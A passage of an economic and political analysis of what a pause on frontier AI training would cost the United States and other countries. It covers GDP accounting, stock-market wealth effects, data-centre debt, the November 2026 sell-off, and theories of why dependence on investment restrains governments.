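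If companies were stocking up before the tariff, "almost nothing" is too low for the same reason as in early 2025. James Hamilton noted in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that inventories made the biggest difference in GDP growth between the second and third quarters. Some of those goods may be chips and servers that companies will install in 2027. Chinn also left out data-centre construction, which uses mostly American labour.

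### Growth without the boom

These shares don't measure how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Anyone who says growth would have been 0.1% without technology investment is assuming that the electricians, engineers, lenders and power stations behind that investment would otherwise have been idle.

When Furman published the 0.1% figure, he added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster. He guessed that these effects could have made up for about half of what AI contributed, which implies slow growth of about 0.8% or 0.9% without the boom.

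A year later, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) tested the idea with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He found that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total, or about 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. The increase is small mainly because of imports. The boom also began when the country was close to full employment and inflation was above target, so the model's central bank responds to the extra spending by raising interest rates, which discourages house building.

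The import-adjusted contributions from Carpinelli and colleagues for the first three quarters of 2025 and from Soto and colleagues for the next two add up to about 0.5% of GDP, while Furman's model gives 0.3% for the whole boom. The methods differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits Furman's earlier guess that other industries would have replaced a large part of the AI spending. He warns that this is one model and that it leaves out any productivity gains from AI. That omission is probably minor for now, since Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

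The writer Matthew Yglesias (2026) applied the same reasoning to an AI slowdown in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. A reader had asked whether slowing AI would wreck the economy and so force politicians to keep racing. Yglesias replied that people who subtract data centres from GDP growth assume the rest of the economy would stay the same, but that the resources AI uses would not otherwise sit idle.

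Some evidence suggests that AI is taking resources from other industries. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, writes that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13% in the third quarter of 2026. Knightley found that business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

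These declines may have causes other than AI. The government has deported many construction workers, and factory building fell after a federal programme of chip subsidies ran down. Mortgage rates are high partly because of inflation. Baker himself doubts the common view that AI borrowing caused most of the past year's rise in long-term interest rates. If the other causes remained after an AI slowdown, homebuilders and factories would recover less than Yglesias expects.

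Even where AI is the cause, the recovery would take time. An electrician who loses a job at a data centre in rural Texas can wire houses, perhaps in another state, but only after a developer has bought land, obtained permits and found buyers. Lower interest rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect on construction. And a company that cancels a data centre might keep the money. In Furman's model, a reversal of the boom would have effects of roughly the same size in the opposite direction, but they would arrive faster. A government could therefore face a bad year even if the economy lost very little in the long run, and it might care more about that year than about the long run if an election were near.

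The imported share of AI spending limits the damage to American jobs, because few American workers have to look for new work when a company cancels an order for Taiwanese chips. Chinn similarly argues that imported equipment supports little other American activity, while building data centres and power stations supports more. The workers most at risk are therefore in construction and power. Under a pause on training, they could finish the sites already under way, which would give other industries longer to absorb them than a data-centre moratorium would.

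### Taiwan and South Korea

The imported chips that economists subtract from American GDP count toward the GDP of the countries that make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea supply roughly 70% of the world's main type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues, and an even larger share of the fast memory that AI chips need. When American companies buy more of these products, exports and growth rise in Taiwan and South Korea.

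Their economies are also much smaller. American output is about $31 trillion a year, South Korea's is a little under $2 trillion, and Taiwan's is around $1 trillion. A $50 billion fall in orders for Taiwanese chips would equal less than 0.2% of American GDP, and lower imports would offset most of that. It would equal about 5% of Taiwan's GDP. Taiwan's actual loss would be smaller, because its companies import some of their machines and materials, but still enough to turn an ordinary year into a recession.

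Taiwan and South Korea would also find it harder to redirect the resources. Construction crews can move from data centres to housing, but an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and can only make chips. TSMC could sell more chips to phone and car makers, though probably at lower prices. A pause that covered only training would still leave demand for both countries' inference chips and memory, but the US government, not Taiwan or South Korea, would decide how much.

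## Share prices, household spending and the cost of a halt

The AI boom has also supported the American economy by making shareholders richer. In Furman's simulation using the Federal Reserve's model, the rise in share prices added about as much to GDP as the data centres did, and the two together lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. A pause that pushed share prices down could therefore eliminate jobs at restaurants and car dealers as well as on building sites.

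### How share prices affect spending

The wealth effect is the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what households own. When share prices rise, some people sell shares and spend the money. Others save less of their pay because their retirement fund looks big enough, and some find it easier to borrow. Economists express the effect in cents of extra spending per extra dollar of wealth.

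The effect of share prices on household spending is hard to measure because good news can raise both at once. If people expect a strong economy next year, households may spend more and investors may pay more for shares, even if neither causes the other. Economists therefore try to hold income and other influences constant.

In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, written for the Banque de France, Bigot and Espic (2026) used quarterly American data from 1990 to 2019 to estimate how much households normally consume at a given level of income and wealth, treating the richest fifth separately. They then modelled each quarter's growth in consumption using changes in income, benefits, credit, unemployment and the S&P 500 (an index of about 500 large American companies), along with consumption's tendency to return to its normal level. When they applied the model to 2025, rising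 wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1% growth in consumption. Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), puts the estimate behind this result at about 2.7 cents of spending per dollar of share wealth.

The Nightly's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, a reprint of an article from The Economist, attributes nearly half of one year's increase in Americans' wealth to AI-related assets. If the same was true of 2025, the wealth effect from AI added about half a percentage point to consumption growth that year, or about a quarter of the total. That equals about 0.35% of GDP, close to the effect of the share-price boom in Furman's simulation.

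Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, uses a slightly lower rate of 2 cents of spending per dollar of share wealth in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* He puts the American market's price-earnings ratio, the price investors pay for each dollar of a company's yearly profit, at about 40. A fall to 30, slightly above the average from 1989 to 2019, would lower share prices by a quarter. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose $10 trillion and cut their spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. At 2.7 cents per dollar, the cut would be $270 billion, or almost 0.9% of GDP.

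*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, models larger falls in the S&P 500, of 25%, 35% and 50%, and projects "substantive declines" in consumption. The table applies the rates of 2 and 2.7 cents to the same three falls, assuming that all household shares fall as much as the index and that GDP is $31 trillion.

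| Fall in share prices | Household loss | Spending cut at 2 cents | Spending cut at 2.7 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10 trillion | $200 billion (0.65% of GDP) | $270 billion (0.9%) |
| 35% | $14 trillion | $280 billion (0.9%) | $380 billion (1.2%) |
| 50% | $20 trillion | $400 billion (1.3%) | $540 billion (1.7%) |

Bivens thinks the smallest of these cuts would slow growth substantially but wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. The Economist, however, estimates that a fall like the one after the dot-com boom would reduce households' net worth by 8% and their spending by 1.6% of GDP, enough for a recession. With household wealth at roughly $175 trillion, this implies a wealth effect of about 3.5 cents per dollar and a larger loss of wealth than Bivens considers.

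The richest tenth of American households own almost nine tenths of household-owned shares, according to the Federal Reserve, and the poorest half own about 1%. Rich people tend to spend only a little of each extra dollar, which helps explain why the wealth effect is only a few cents per dollar. But a fall in share prices would also harm many people who own few shares or none. A builder may lose a month's work, for example, when a wealthy couple postpone a kitchen renovation that they can easily do without.

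The wealth effect would be smaller in other countries. Bigot and Espic report that shares made up nearly 40% of household wealth in the United States in 2025 but only 15% in France, where many of those shares are in businesses that don't trade on a stock exchange. A French government that supported a pause would therefore risk a smaller fall in household spending, though French exports to the United States could still decline.

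### A slowdown or a recession

Most forecasts that economists published in November 2026 were for slower growth without a recession. Chinn considered what would happen if the market lost $3 trillion and didn't recover by the end of the year. If spending fell by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, consumption would be about $80 billion, or 0.4%, lower. It had grown by 2.5% over the previous year, so it would probably keep growing. But Chinn warned that disorder in financial markets also makes people uncertain, which reduces spending further, and concluded, "So who knows."

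The forecasting firm Capital Economics was also fairly optimistic. Its economist Neil Shearing estimated that a retreat from AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). His colleague Stephen Brown pointed out that data centres take years to build, so companies would probably finish current projects even if they planned fewer new ones. Brown's forecast depends on demand for AI services staying firm.

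Capital Economics also expects AI investment to fall in 2028 even without a pause. If it is right, a government that rejected a pause in order to protect this investment might lose some of it anyway.

Oxford Economics thought a technology downturn could pull American growth below 1% in 2026, although it considered the economy less exposed than in the dot-com years (Fortune, 2025). The IMF estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter lending, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points that year. In October it warned again that weak AI profits could lower the value of related assets.

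The economist Paul Krugman is much more pessimistic. In *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026), he wrote that if AI is a bubble, its collapse "will almost surely cause a recession", probably worse than the one that followed the dot-com boom. He expects a slow recovery, with high unemployment for several years. This is worth taking seriously because unemployment kept rising for more than a year and a half after the dot-com recession ended, even though that recession was short and mild by most measures.

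The Wall Street Journal also reported that an AI bust would deal the economy "a painful hit", but that economists and business leaders disagreed about its size. Many thought a large contraction in AI investment "could cripple economic growth" (quoted in Political Wire, *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy*, 2026).

Part of this disagreement is about whether the damage would spread. Chinn and Shearing mostly add up the direct losses in investment and consumption. Krugman points to earlier bubbles, after which companies and lenders stayed cautious for years. He also expects the government's response to be too weak. In Furman's model, by contrast, the central bank could lower interest rates if the boom ended.

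The effect of a halt also depends on how fast the economy is growing. Bivens estimated that AI investment and the wealth effect together had added close to 1% to GDP over a year, even after rounding up aggressively. Suddenly losing all of that could cause a recession in an economy growing at 1%, but probably not in one growing at 3%.

These forecasts are all about a crash, in which investors decide that AI will earn less than they had hoped. A pause would differ because customers might want AI as much as ever. A government could also announce the terms in advance and help the central bank prepare. But companies can respond to a crash by cutting prices or changing their plans, while a pause would legally bar them from training certain models.

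### Debt and data centres

A fall in share prices does more damage when borrowers can't repay their loans. In the dot-com crash, shareholders lost heavily, but most banks survived because young companies had raised money by selling shares rather than borrowing. In 2008 the losses hit lenders, who then stopped lending even to healthy businesses.

Technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of profits. In June 2026, Myers West told the Senate banking committee that this was changing (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). She co-directs the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of large technology companies. She cited Morgan Stanley estimates that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. They would have to raise the remaining $1.5 trillion or so from lenders and investors.

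Some of this debt is hard to see. A technology company can set up a separate legal entity that borrows money, builds a data centre and rents it to the company, so the loan doesn't appear in the company's own accounts. Private credit funds, which lend without going through a bank or the bond market, supply a growing share of the money. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, warned in May that outsiders know little about such lending.

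Myers West also worried about AI companies that invest in and buy from one another. Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would build data centres full of Nvidia's systems. OpenAI has promised $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to the cloud company CoreWeave. These four contracts total $610 billion, which OpenAI can pay only if its revenue grows enormously. If a pause slowed that growth, OpenAI's suppliers might have trouble repaying their own lenders.

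Finance experts disagree about how dangerous these links are. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) quotes answers to a survey by the university's Clark Center. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought the flow of money between AI companies made the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT disagreed, arguing that a loan from a chip supplier to its customer keeps the risk inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain, but noted that Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow.

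Steve Kaplan of Chicago agreed that there was a broader risk to the economy but thought the expected benefits made it well worth taking. John Cochrane of Stanford worried more about shocks that hit many industries at once, such as a war or a financial crisis.

Bivens found little sign in national data of dangerous borrowing, because companies could still pay for most of their investment out of profits. But his data ended in 2025, and he acknowledged that such figures can miss risks that financial firms have hidden.

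Investors became more worried later in 2026. In October the cost of insuring technology companies' debt against default reached a record, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026). By 5 November it cost about $1.27 million a year to insure $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for five years. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies roughly a two-in-three chance that CoreWeave will default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking on the risk. Insuring Intel's debt cost about an eighth as much, though that was a record for Intel.

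Companies like CoreWeave, which borrow to buy chips and rent them out, would therefore be among the first to fail in a long pause. Their shareholders and some lenders would lose money, but the chips would still work, and a stronger company could buy them cheaply to run existing models. New owners took over fibre-optic cables in much the same way after the telecoms boom of the 1990s.

### What happened in November 2026

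The November market swings are the closest thing so far to a market test of limits on AI. Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships in the 3 November midterms. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data-centre construction, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

The S&P 500 rose 1.6% the next day, helped by a fall of more than 8% in the oil price. But investors sold shares in companies that supply data centres. The power producer Vistra lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes cooling and electrical equipment, lost 13%. Some of the largest technology companies, which pay for the data centres, gained.

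On 5 November the fall spread to nearly the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported that the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, its worst day since Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell only 2% to 4%. Gioino estimated that American shares lost about $3 trillion in value, the amount in Chinn's example.

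Reporters and analysts mostly blamed the fall on fears that data-centre construction would slow. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) linked it to the change of control in Congress. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

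But politics was probably not the only cause. AI shares had already had several bad days since mid-October, high interest rates were making it harder for smaller companies to borrow, and some chip companies had just reported disappointing results. The election also changed the outlook for taxes, trade and much else. So $3 trillion is a rough upper limit on the share value lost that day because of possible data-centre bans.

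Nvidia's later losses had even less to do with regulation. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, pointed to a board investigation into chief executive Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and a high inflation figure. The shares fell by as much as 10% after reports that the board was preparing to remove Huang, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia board weighs Huang's future as shares tumble* (2026). His exit deepened the losses, and by 20 November the shares had fallen more than 29% since the end of October despite strong results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026).

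One company's boardroom crisis affected Nvidia's share price more than the prospect of construction bans in several states. A government considering a pause would have to compare its effects with the sharp market falls that often happen anyway.

### Delayed profits and lost profits

A share's price depends on the profits investors expect and how long they must wait for them. A pause could therefore lower share prices even if AI companies kept all their current customers. Prices would fall further if investors thought the pause had eliminated future profits rather than delayed them.

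Take a company whose shares cost 40 times its yearly profit, and whose investors want a return of 8% a year. Suppose a pause keeps its profit flat for one year, after which every later year's profit arrives a year late. Then:

*New price = (old price + one year's profit) ÷ 1.08*

The price falls 5%, from 40 to about 38 times profit. A two-year delay reduces it by about 10%. These figures don't depend on how fast the company expected to grow, because investors still get the growth, only later.

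Slower growth that lasts is much more expensive. If a company's profits grow at a steady rate, its price is:

*Price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)*

If investors require an 8% return, lowering expected growth from 5% to 4% cuts the share price by a quarter, even though next year's profit stays the same. Shareholders could therefore lose 10% from a two-year pause if they believed it would end on time, and far more if they expected permanent limits to follow.

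A pause would usually do more than delay AI companies' plans. They would have to keep paying interest, and their chips would age. Rivals could catch up with the best existing models, which would force the leading companies to charge less. The leaders would save money on training, but probably not enough to make up for losing their advantage.

Bivens notes that AI could greatly raise productivity and still earn its makers little profit if competition kept prices low. Customers would then gain some of what shareholders lost. When AI share prices fall, shareholders can therefore lose much more than the economy as a whole.

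### How the design changes the cost

**A training limit that leaves inference running** would do the least direct damage and preserve the demand for AI services that Capital Economics' forecast depends on. If investors expected all American profits to arrive two years late, the 10% fall in share prices would cost households about $4 trillion and reduce their spending by $80 billion to $110 billion, or around 0.3% of GDP. This estimate is probably too high for a pure delay, since most American companies don't train frontier models. Some lost construction would add to the damage.

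The main objection is that investors have paid for progress that hasn't happened yet. Few of them would pay 40 times profits for a company that could only sell today's models. If they took even a narrow limit as a sign that governments would keep AI from improving much, share prices could fall by a quarter or more, and household spending could fall too. Frontier developers would suffer most, because their value depends most on future models. Lenders might also refuse to refinance data centres whose owners had counted on training contracts.

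Nobody can rule this out on present evidence, but a government could reduce the danger through the terms of the pause. A fixed end date, or clear conditions for resuming, would give investors a reason to treat profits as delayed rather than lost. This conflicts with safety, however, because researchers may not know in advance how long they need. A government that promised to resume after a year whatever the researchers found would protect share prices by giving up much of the purpose of the pause.

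A construction ban would first hurt builders, power companies and equipment makers, whose future profits depend on new orders. Companies that already own data centres could gain in the short run, because customers would compete for limited capacity. The share price changes on 4 November fit this pattern, but shares in the largest technology companies fell a day later, which suggests that investors saw a limit to the benefit.

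The cost would depend heavily on whether the ban covered sites already under construction. If companies could finish those sites, work would decline over several years, as in Brown's forecast. A ban that stopped construction partway through, as Senator Sanders' bill would, could put construction workers out of a job within weeks and leave borrowers with unfinished buildings that earned nothing.

To find out how strongly people would oppose a pause, a private investor who holds AI shares modelled a two-year international halt beginning in 2028. In the central case, spending on training falls 90% and AI progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed. The S&P 500 drops 28% at once but is only 18% lower after a year.

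Frontier AI companies lose 69% of their value at first, chipmakers 56%, hyperscalers 34% and companies outside AI 12%. Companies outside AI fall mostly because frightened investors sell shares of all kinds, and they recover almost completely within a year.

Given Bivens's figure for household shareholdings, a 28% fall in share prices would reduce household wealth by about $11 trillion and yearly spending by $220 billion to $300 billion, or 0.7% to 1% of GDP. If prices recovered as the investor expects, the reduction in spending would shrink to about 0.5% or 0.6% of GDP. Spending usually takes several quarters to respond fully to a change in wealth, so a quick recovery might prevent much of the larger reduction.

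The length of the halt makes little difference in this model. The S&P 500 falls by 27.5% if the halt lasts one year and 29.6% if it lasts four. Most of the lost revenue comes after the halt, because the investor assumes that regulators will then hold AI progress to half its unregulated speed. If they allowed three quarters of that speed, the fall would be 24.5%. The central estimate therefore covers both the halt and the many years of regulation after it, which helps explain why it is much larger than the 10% for a two-year delay.

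The investor also assumes that, without a halt, GDP growth would gradually rise to 30% a year by 2040 and yearly AI revenue would reach $200 trillion, which is more than the whole world produces now. In the model, share prices before the halt already reflect this growth. If they reflected less of it, they would fall less. The investor calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and the model contains no estimate of lost jobs.

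An international halt might cost American shareholders less than one that applied only in the United States. If Chinese companies had to stop too, they couldn't take their American rivals' customers during the halt, so American companies would recover more of their lost profit afterwards. But chip sales would fall around the world, which would make the halt worse for Taiwan and South Korea. On 5 November, shares fell by 3.2% in Taiwan and 5.3% in South Korea merely because American construction might slow.

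### The output that a halt would postpone

Share prices also leave out most of what the wider public would gain or lose from better AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the years to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, so a two-year halt would postpone very little output. In their extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year, and even a short halt would postpone a great deal.

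The extreme scenario also leaves nearly one in five people in cognitive work unemployed and reduces workers' share of national income from 60% to 45%. A halt would postpone these losses. Workers would therefore benefit most from the extra time to adjust in the same scenario where a halt gave up the most growth.

Share prices can be high even when investors think AI is dangerous. Yglesias says that people who worry about AI risk have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia. They expect AI to become very powerful, which is good for the shares unless it ends in disaster. An investor can't profit from a bet that everyone will die, so a small chance of extinction has little effect on prices.

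A smaller disaster might persuade governments to order a halt. Share prices would probably fall before any minister acted, as investors anticipated lawsuits, lost customers and new rules. The cost of the halt itself would be only any further fall, and a halt that convinced people the danger was under control might even reverse some of the losses.

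## Why dependence on investment can restrain a government: theory and past cases

A rich country could survive a pause that cost it 1% of GDP for a year or two, but its leaders might still refuse one. One explanation from political science is structural dependence, the idea that governments avoid policies investors dislike because jobs, growth and tax revenue depend on private investment.

### Punishment without a plot

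The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". He argued that a society designed to resist change would automatically punish every attempt at it, and he thought markets already work this way. A government can order its officials to do their jobs, but it can't order a company to invest or hire, so it has to make investing worthwhile. If a new tax or safety rule makes investing less worthwhile, companies invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters remove the politicians from office, though the executives keep their posts.

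Businesses can restrain a government without conspiring or even making a threat. A manager who cancels an expansion because a regulation is coming is only being prudent. Lindblom's example was a chemical plant in his own town that gave off a bad smell and irritated people's eyes. The town and the state both hesitated to stop this because they feared the plant would move. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, uses the same reasoning to explain why no party would double the minimum wage overnight, no matter how many voters liked the idea.

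Lindblom accepted that governments can sometimes pass reforms that business opposes. "Change is repressed, not wholly stopped," he wrote. Companies learn to live with some reforms, and governments can soften others with tax breaks or loan guarantees. He also thought that business people often exaggerate. For example, the carmaker Chrysler blamed environmental rules for its financial troubles, a claim he considered almost certainly false. His theory is therefore closer to the weak version of the argument about AI, in which dependence makes a pause more expensive, than to the strong version, in which it makes a pause impossible.

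### Why officials protect business confidence unasked

In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977, reprinted in Jacobin in 2020), the sociologist Fred Block argued that governments tend to serve business owners, even when the owners have no common plan, because officials of every ideology need a reasonably healthy economy. Taxing and borrowing to fund the state become harder in a slump, and officials lose public support when unemployment rises. Because private investors largely determine how healthy the economy is, they have a veto over policy that they never need to use deliberately.

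Block called investors' overall view of a country's prospects "business confidence". He considered it short-sighted because it depends on each investor's expected profit, not on whether a policy would be good for business in the long run. If he is right, investors could lose confidence in a country that paused AI, even if the pause prevented a disaster that would have ruined them.

Lobbying is secondary in this theory. Block compared it to the icing on a cake, since officials would protect investment even if no company lobbied them. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether an official who opposes a pause is responding to AI companies or to the growth figures.

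Block thought business's veto stops working in major wars, deep depressions and periods of reconstruction. In a war, governments control the movement of money across borders, and military orders keep factories busy whatever investors think. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so the threat to withdraw it loses its force. Franklin Roosevelt could take the United States off the gold standard in 1933 partly because investors had nowhere safer to send their money. Block expected business to regain its veto, and officials to give up some of their new powers, once the economy recovered.

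A pause on training frontier models differs from the reforms Lindblom and Block had in mind because it would fall on a few companies and their suppliers. Investors in other industries might welcome cheaper electricity, lower interest rates and a larger supply of electricians. An AI developer's threat to move abroad is also weaker than that of Lindblom's chemical plant. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) notes that OpenAI had threatened to relocate if the US government did not give it enough support. But a frontier developer needs a huge number of advanced chips wherever it goes, and the United States can refuse to license their export. The investors' veto would be strongest if a pause frightened investors in general, as in the worst stock-market scenarios.

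### When the dependence binds

The political scientists Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a mathematical model to test the theory, which Lindblom and Block had argued only in words. They found that a government with the right taxes and transfers in place can shift almost any amount of consumption from owners to workers without reducing investment, so in that sense the theory is false. But it may be true in another sense, because investment falls when owners expect such a policy, before it takes effect.

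An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a company invests $100, gets back $110 a year later, and can deduct the whole investment from its taxable profit.

- With a 20% tax, the deduction saves the company $20, so the investment costs it $80. It keeps $88 of the $110, a return of 10%.
- With a 40% tax, the investment costs $60 and the company keeps $66. The return is still 10%.
- If the tax is 20% now but will be 40% next year, the investment costs $80 and the company keeps only $66. It loses 17.5%.

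A high tax of this kind does not reduce investment once it is stable, but an expected increase does. In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) extended this result to cases where money moves freely between countries. They found that this mobility further limits how much governments can tax capital only when investors expect taxes to rise.

In practice, dependence on investment seems to constrain governments modestly. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank, 1992) studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. When business investment was low, governments tended to reduce the tax burden on companies, especially during economic crises. But the response was relatively small, and Swank concluded that "governments have choices". The data are old and cover only taxes, which a government can change by a point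 or two, so they are less informative about a rule that bans an activity altogether.

The first half of Przeworski and Wallerstein's result doesn't fully apply to a pause either. A well-designed tax leaves an investment as attractive as before, but a ban on training removes one of the main reasons to buy AI chips. A government could encourage other investment, but it couldn't keep AI investment unchanged.

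If a legislature debated a pause for a year, data-centre construction could fall throughout that year, before the pause had made anyone safer. The market fall of 5 November 2026, which analysts linked to construction limits that were not yet law, is at least consistent with this. Demand for chips, however, could rise. Barnett worries that states expecting a global ban on advanced AI would stockpile computing power first, and companies might hurry to finish their largest training runs. A government could avoid much of both effects by acting quickly, but it would have less time to consult the people affected.

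### What voters remember

Officials fear a downturn mainly because voters tend to punish them for it. Political scientists have collected evidence since the 1930s that hard times hurt incumbents. Achen (2012) reports in *When Is Myopic Retrospection Rational?* that nearly all of these studies find that only the last year or two before an election seems to matter, and that voters respond to changes in the economy rather than to its level. Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, compares the result to choosing a president largely by coin toss.

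The timing of a pause could therefore matter as much to a leader as its total cost. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2% a year and a pause reduces output by 1% in the first year of a four-year term. Growth is then 1%, 2%, 2% and 2%. The country stays 1% poorer than it would have been, but voters see an ordinary year before they vote. If the lost output returns in the fourth year, growth that year is about 3%, and the leader may even benefit. A leader who began the same pause in an election year could lose the election.

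Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that voters mean to judge a president on economic growth over the whole term, but judge on the last year instead because it comes to mind more easily. When the researchers gave them the figure for the whole term, voters stopped giving the election year extra weight. Other researchers have found that voters consider earlier years even without this help, so a leader can't count on them to forget.

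Voters also tend not to reward prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in damage. A pause would be a kind of preparedness, and if it succeeded, voters would not see the harm it had prevented.

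A later study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's summary of it, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, argues that legislators underestimate how much the public cares about preparing. Both findings could be right if people value preparedness when someone draws their attention to it but seldom notice it otherwise. A leader who wanted credit for a pause would then have to keep explaining its purpose.

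### The leader's choice as an inequality

A few symbols can show how these pressures combine. Assume a leader approves a pause only if:

*c × p × s × D > b × L*

- *L* is the economic loss at home while the leader is in office.
- *b*, for blame, is the fraction of that loss that counts against the leader.
- *D* is the damage an AI disaster would do worldwide.
- *p* is how much the pause reduces the probability of the disaster.
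- *s* is the home country's share of the damage.
- *c*, for credit, is the fraction of the avoided damage at home that the leader takes into account, given that it lies in the future and nobody will ever see it.

These numbers are only illustrative. Let *L* be $300 billion, about 1% of American GDP, and let *D* be $50 trillion. Suppose that a pause in one country lowers the probability of disaster by 2 percentage points, that a quarter of the damage would fall on that country, that the leader counts a tenth of it, and that voters blame the leader for the whole loss.

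The pause avoids $1 trillion in damage worldwide, far more than it costs the home country. The home country's share of that benefit is $250 billion, slightly less than its loss. Its leader counts only $25 billion of the benefit, so the pause seems to the leader to cost twelve times what it is worth. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Benefit the leader counts | Loss the leader counts | Pause? |
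|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 billion | $300 billion | No |
| Narrower pause: *L* is $100 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion | No |
| Early in the term: *b* is 0.3 | $25 billion | $90 billion | No |
| Rivals also stop: *p* is 10 points | $125 billion | $300 billion | No |
| A serious accident has happened: *c* is 0.5 | $125 billion | $300 billion | No |
| Rivals also stop, and the pause is narrower | $125 billion | $100 billion | Yes |
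| Accident early in the term | $125 billion | $90 billion | Yes |

With these numbers, no single change is enough, but some pairs of changes are. Economic dependence mostly affects *L*. It can make a pause much less likely but can't rule one out by itself, because a large enough increase on the other side of the comparison would outweigh any finite loss.

The result is very sensitive to *D* and *p*, which nobody knows well. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would consider $50 trillion too low, and at twelve times that figure the leader in the first row would be indifferent. The inequality omits the military disadvantage of stopping while a rival continues, which would belong on the right-hand side. *c* also depends on more than votes, because a president who believed that AI might kill his young grandchildren would discount the danger by less than nine tenths even though they could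 not vote.

### Dependence on AI in particular

The AI Now Institute sees companies and governments as deliberately creating this dependence. It pointed out in its 2025 report that seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, so the whole stock market depended on AI's success. It also objected to public support for data centres, calling that support at best a hedge and at worst a subsidy for the companies' risky bets.

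The AI Now Institute thinks the race with China makes AI companies "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail", because their allies can present any call for accountability as a threat to the national interest. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) adds that the US government supports the industry through military and surveillance contracts, weak antitrust enforcement, and investors who take government jobs.

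A government that considers a company too important to fail can still restrain it, and may find this easier if the company needs public money. The AI Now Institute's argument therefore better explains why officials would rescue AI companies than why they would refuse a pause. It also depends more on politics than Lindblom's does. If officials stopped believing in the race, the strategic half of the argument would no longer hold, whereas the punishment Lindblom describes would follow whatever they believed.

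Barnett thinks dependence comes mainly from use. As AI becomes part of the economy, the military and people's daily lives, perhaps as a companion, people can more easily see what they would lose by restraining it. He also expects reliance on AI to give the companies that make it more political influence, which they would use to deepen that reliance. He considers company influence reversible but dependence difficult to reverse. This is plausible, since a legislature can restrict lobbying within months but can't quickly remove AI from hospitals and offices.

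However, much of this dependence is on models that already exist, and Barnett would let people keep using them. He also accepts that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI. The more people rely on AI without liking it, the less we can infer from their reliance about how they would react to a halt in training.

In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that the value of AI investments depends on government support, because developers need permits, electricity, favourable copyright rules and public contracts. If the investment went away and AI became embarrassing to politicians, they might withdraw that support, which would frighten investors further.

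Leicht also thinks some investments must fail even if AI succeeds. Investors are betting both that a few countries will run AI for the whole world and that every country will build its own data centres, and these bets can't all pay off. When some fail, the public may conclude that AI was a bubble, even though the leading developers could continue with computing power they had mostly paid for in advance.

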